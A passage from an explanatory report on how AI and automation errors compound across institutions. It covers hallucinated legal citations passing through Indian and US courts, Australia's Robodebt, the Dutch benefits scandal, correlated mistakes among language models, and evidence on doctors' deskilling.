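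The Supreme Court set aside both orders in July 2026, 22 months after the first order, and sent the case back to the tribunal. It held that a ruling that relies on invented precedents "is no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they made no difference to the result. They may have made no difference in this case, because the appeal tribunal also relied on the guarantee's clause on mergers. The Supreme Court gave no opinion on who should win.

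This is the clearest documented case of an AI error passing from one institution to another. The appeal tribunal was supposed to catch the first institution's errors, but it missed this one because judges normally assume that cited cases exist. The error got through only these two institutions before a lawyer stopped it. The harm would have been much greater if other courts had cited the tribunal's ruling in unrelated cases, but nobody seems to have shown that this happened.

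American judges have made similar mistakes. In October 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled an order in a dispute over Mississippi's restrictions on teaching about diversity and removed the judge from the case. A law clerk had used AI to draft an earlier order that cited a nonexistent decision, included invented parts of the legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A state judge in Oklahoma has also admitted that one of his orders cited two invented cases.

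Large organisations with plenty of staff to check their work have also published or filed documents with apparent errors or made-up material. Atherton lists an emergency bankruptcy motion that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, reportedly filed with AI-generated errors in April 2026. He also lists a report by the consultancy KPMG that allegedly contained made-up citations and inaccurate case studies of AI agents. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs reportedly published a white paper with fictitious references, and Atherton noted in an earlier roundup that the country's draft AI policy had the same problem. An invented study in a white paper could influence a law, but none of these entries identifies a decision that such errors changed.

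The strongest argument that the damage exceeds the sum of these incidents is the time that checking takes. The Supreme Court of India asked its readers to imagine the hardship if courts had to verify every case that a lawyer cites. At three minutes per citation, a brief with 60 citations would take three hours to check, whether the lawyer was honest or careless.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that can do some of this checking. But a search that only confirmed each case's name and number would have passed two of the Indian tribunal's six precedents, because those cases were real and only the passages were invented. Legal Reader reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 46% were misdescriptions of real cases or false quotations. Somebody has to read the judgment to catch those. Nobody has measured how much time courts now spend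 on this checking, so an increase is plausible but unproven.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple averaging rule, not machine learning, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income over longer periods, often a whole year. The software divided that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Unless the person could show otherwise, the government treated the difference as unreported income and demanded money back.

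Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The software would average her earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and flag that amount as unreported income for every fortnight of her claim.

The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

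Robodebt is relevant to AI because none of its main faults depended on the software being simple. An annual income total doesn't show when in the year someone earned the money, so a neural network given the same records could not have worked that out either. Automation also removed the staff who used to check discrepancies with employers, and people had to find their own payslips from several years earlier. By early 2017 the government was starting about as many reviews in a week as it had previously done in a year.

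The scheme did more damage than its individual errors added up to, because correcting one case left the scheme unchanged. The average wrongful claim was only about A$4,000, so each looked like a small dispute over one person's records. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts for that reason. But the tribunal didn't publish those decisions and the government didn't appeal them, so the government could keep using averaging on everyone else.

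Machine learning was only part of the cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. For years the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters over small errors such as a missing signature, and made them repay a whole year's benefits or more. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to choose which applications staff should examine. The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory.

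A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. The government has since recognised more than 35,000 as victims.

Here one failure caused others. Parents whom the tax authority judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan, which pushed some into debts they could not pay. For years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the demand for full repayment.

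Other claims about the scandal's effects are harder to establish. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities took more than 1,100 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2020. When it later compared these families with similar ones, it found no general sign that the scandal had made removal more likely. The harsh repayment policy would have ruined many families even if officials had chosen every case by hand, so the algorithm better explains who came under suspicion than how badly the state treated them.

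### Language models that make the same mistakes

Robodebt applied one rule to everyone. Tests suggest that even organisations that buy different AI models get less variety than they might expect. Besides the 71 models that often chose the same wrong answers, Kim and colleagues tested a larger set of 349. Every pair in that set agreed on wrong answers more often than the 12.7% expected from random choice. In the smaller set, two closely related models from Meta, one of which could also process images, agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong.

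An earlier test, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), gave 37 models more than 12,000 questions, most with ten possible answers. All 37 failed the same 160 questions. On one of these they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Some of these shared failures may reflect errors in the official answers, which would make correct models appear wrong.

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

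Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often the other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. This baseline is fairer, but it can hide a fault that every model shares.

When one model misses another's error, the miss matters more to the person relying on the check than why the two models agreed. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. The judge found that 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). After he filed more fake citations, she entered judgment against his client without ruling on the merits. The AI reviews may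 not have included a check for fake cases, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers shared the first model's mistakes.

All the measurements of shared error come from tests. None of them shows that real applicants or patients suffered because several organisations' models failed on the same people.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

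The comparison used only examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be pure chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

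The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI pointing out growths may become less attentive without it. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so doctors could have missed more growths because they were tired or hurried.

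The results with AI support that doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had it. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so for lost skill alone to explain the drop, it would have to outweigh that benefit within three months. A heavier workload or a healthier group of patients would explain lower rates both with and without AI.

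The study is a good reason to look for lost skill, but it can't establish that AI caused the loss. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use AI routinely or work without it for a year, then have both groups examine patients unaided.

### Which mechanisms are real so far

Three mechanisms have caused harm outside a laboratory. In Robodebt, small errors added up, so that the average claim was modest but the total was enormous. Many Robodebt cases also failed together because the same rule produced them all. In the Dutch scandal, one failure caused another, as happened over a much shorter chain in the Indian insolvency case. Robodebt, the largest of these examples, involved no machine learning, and machine learning caused only part of the harm in the Dutch scandal, so both are better evidence about careless automation by governments than about modern AI.

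Different language models make some of the same mistakes in tests, but the effect on people hasn't been measured. The evidence for lost skill is weaker, because the Polish result has other plausible explanations. The loss of trust in courts and science is also still a conjecture. Fake references have become more common in papers, but that doesn't show that readers have stopped believing what they read or now believe more false things.

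There is no good evidence yet of a cascade that keeps growing by itself, or of AI errors destroying an institution's ability to correct them. People did correct the wrongful debts and the Indian ruling, but slowly, and the corrections usually depended on someone outside the system having the time, money or legal help to object.
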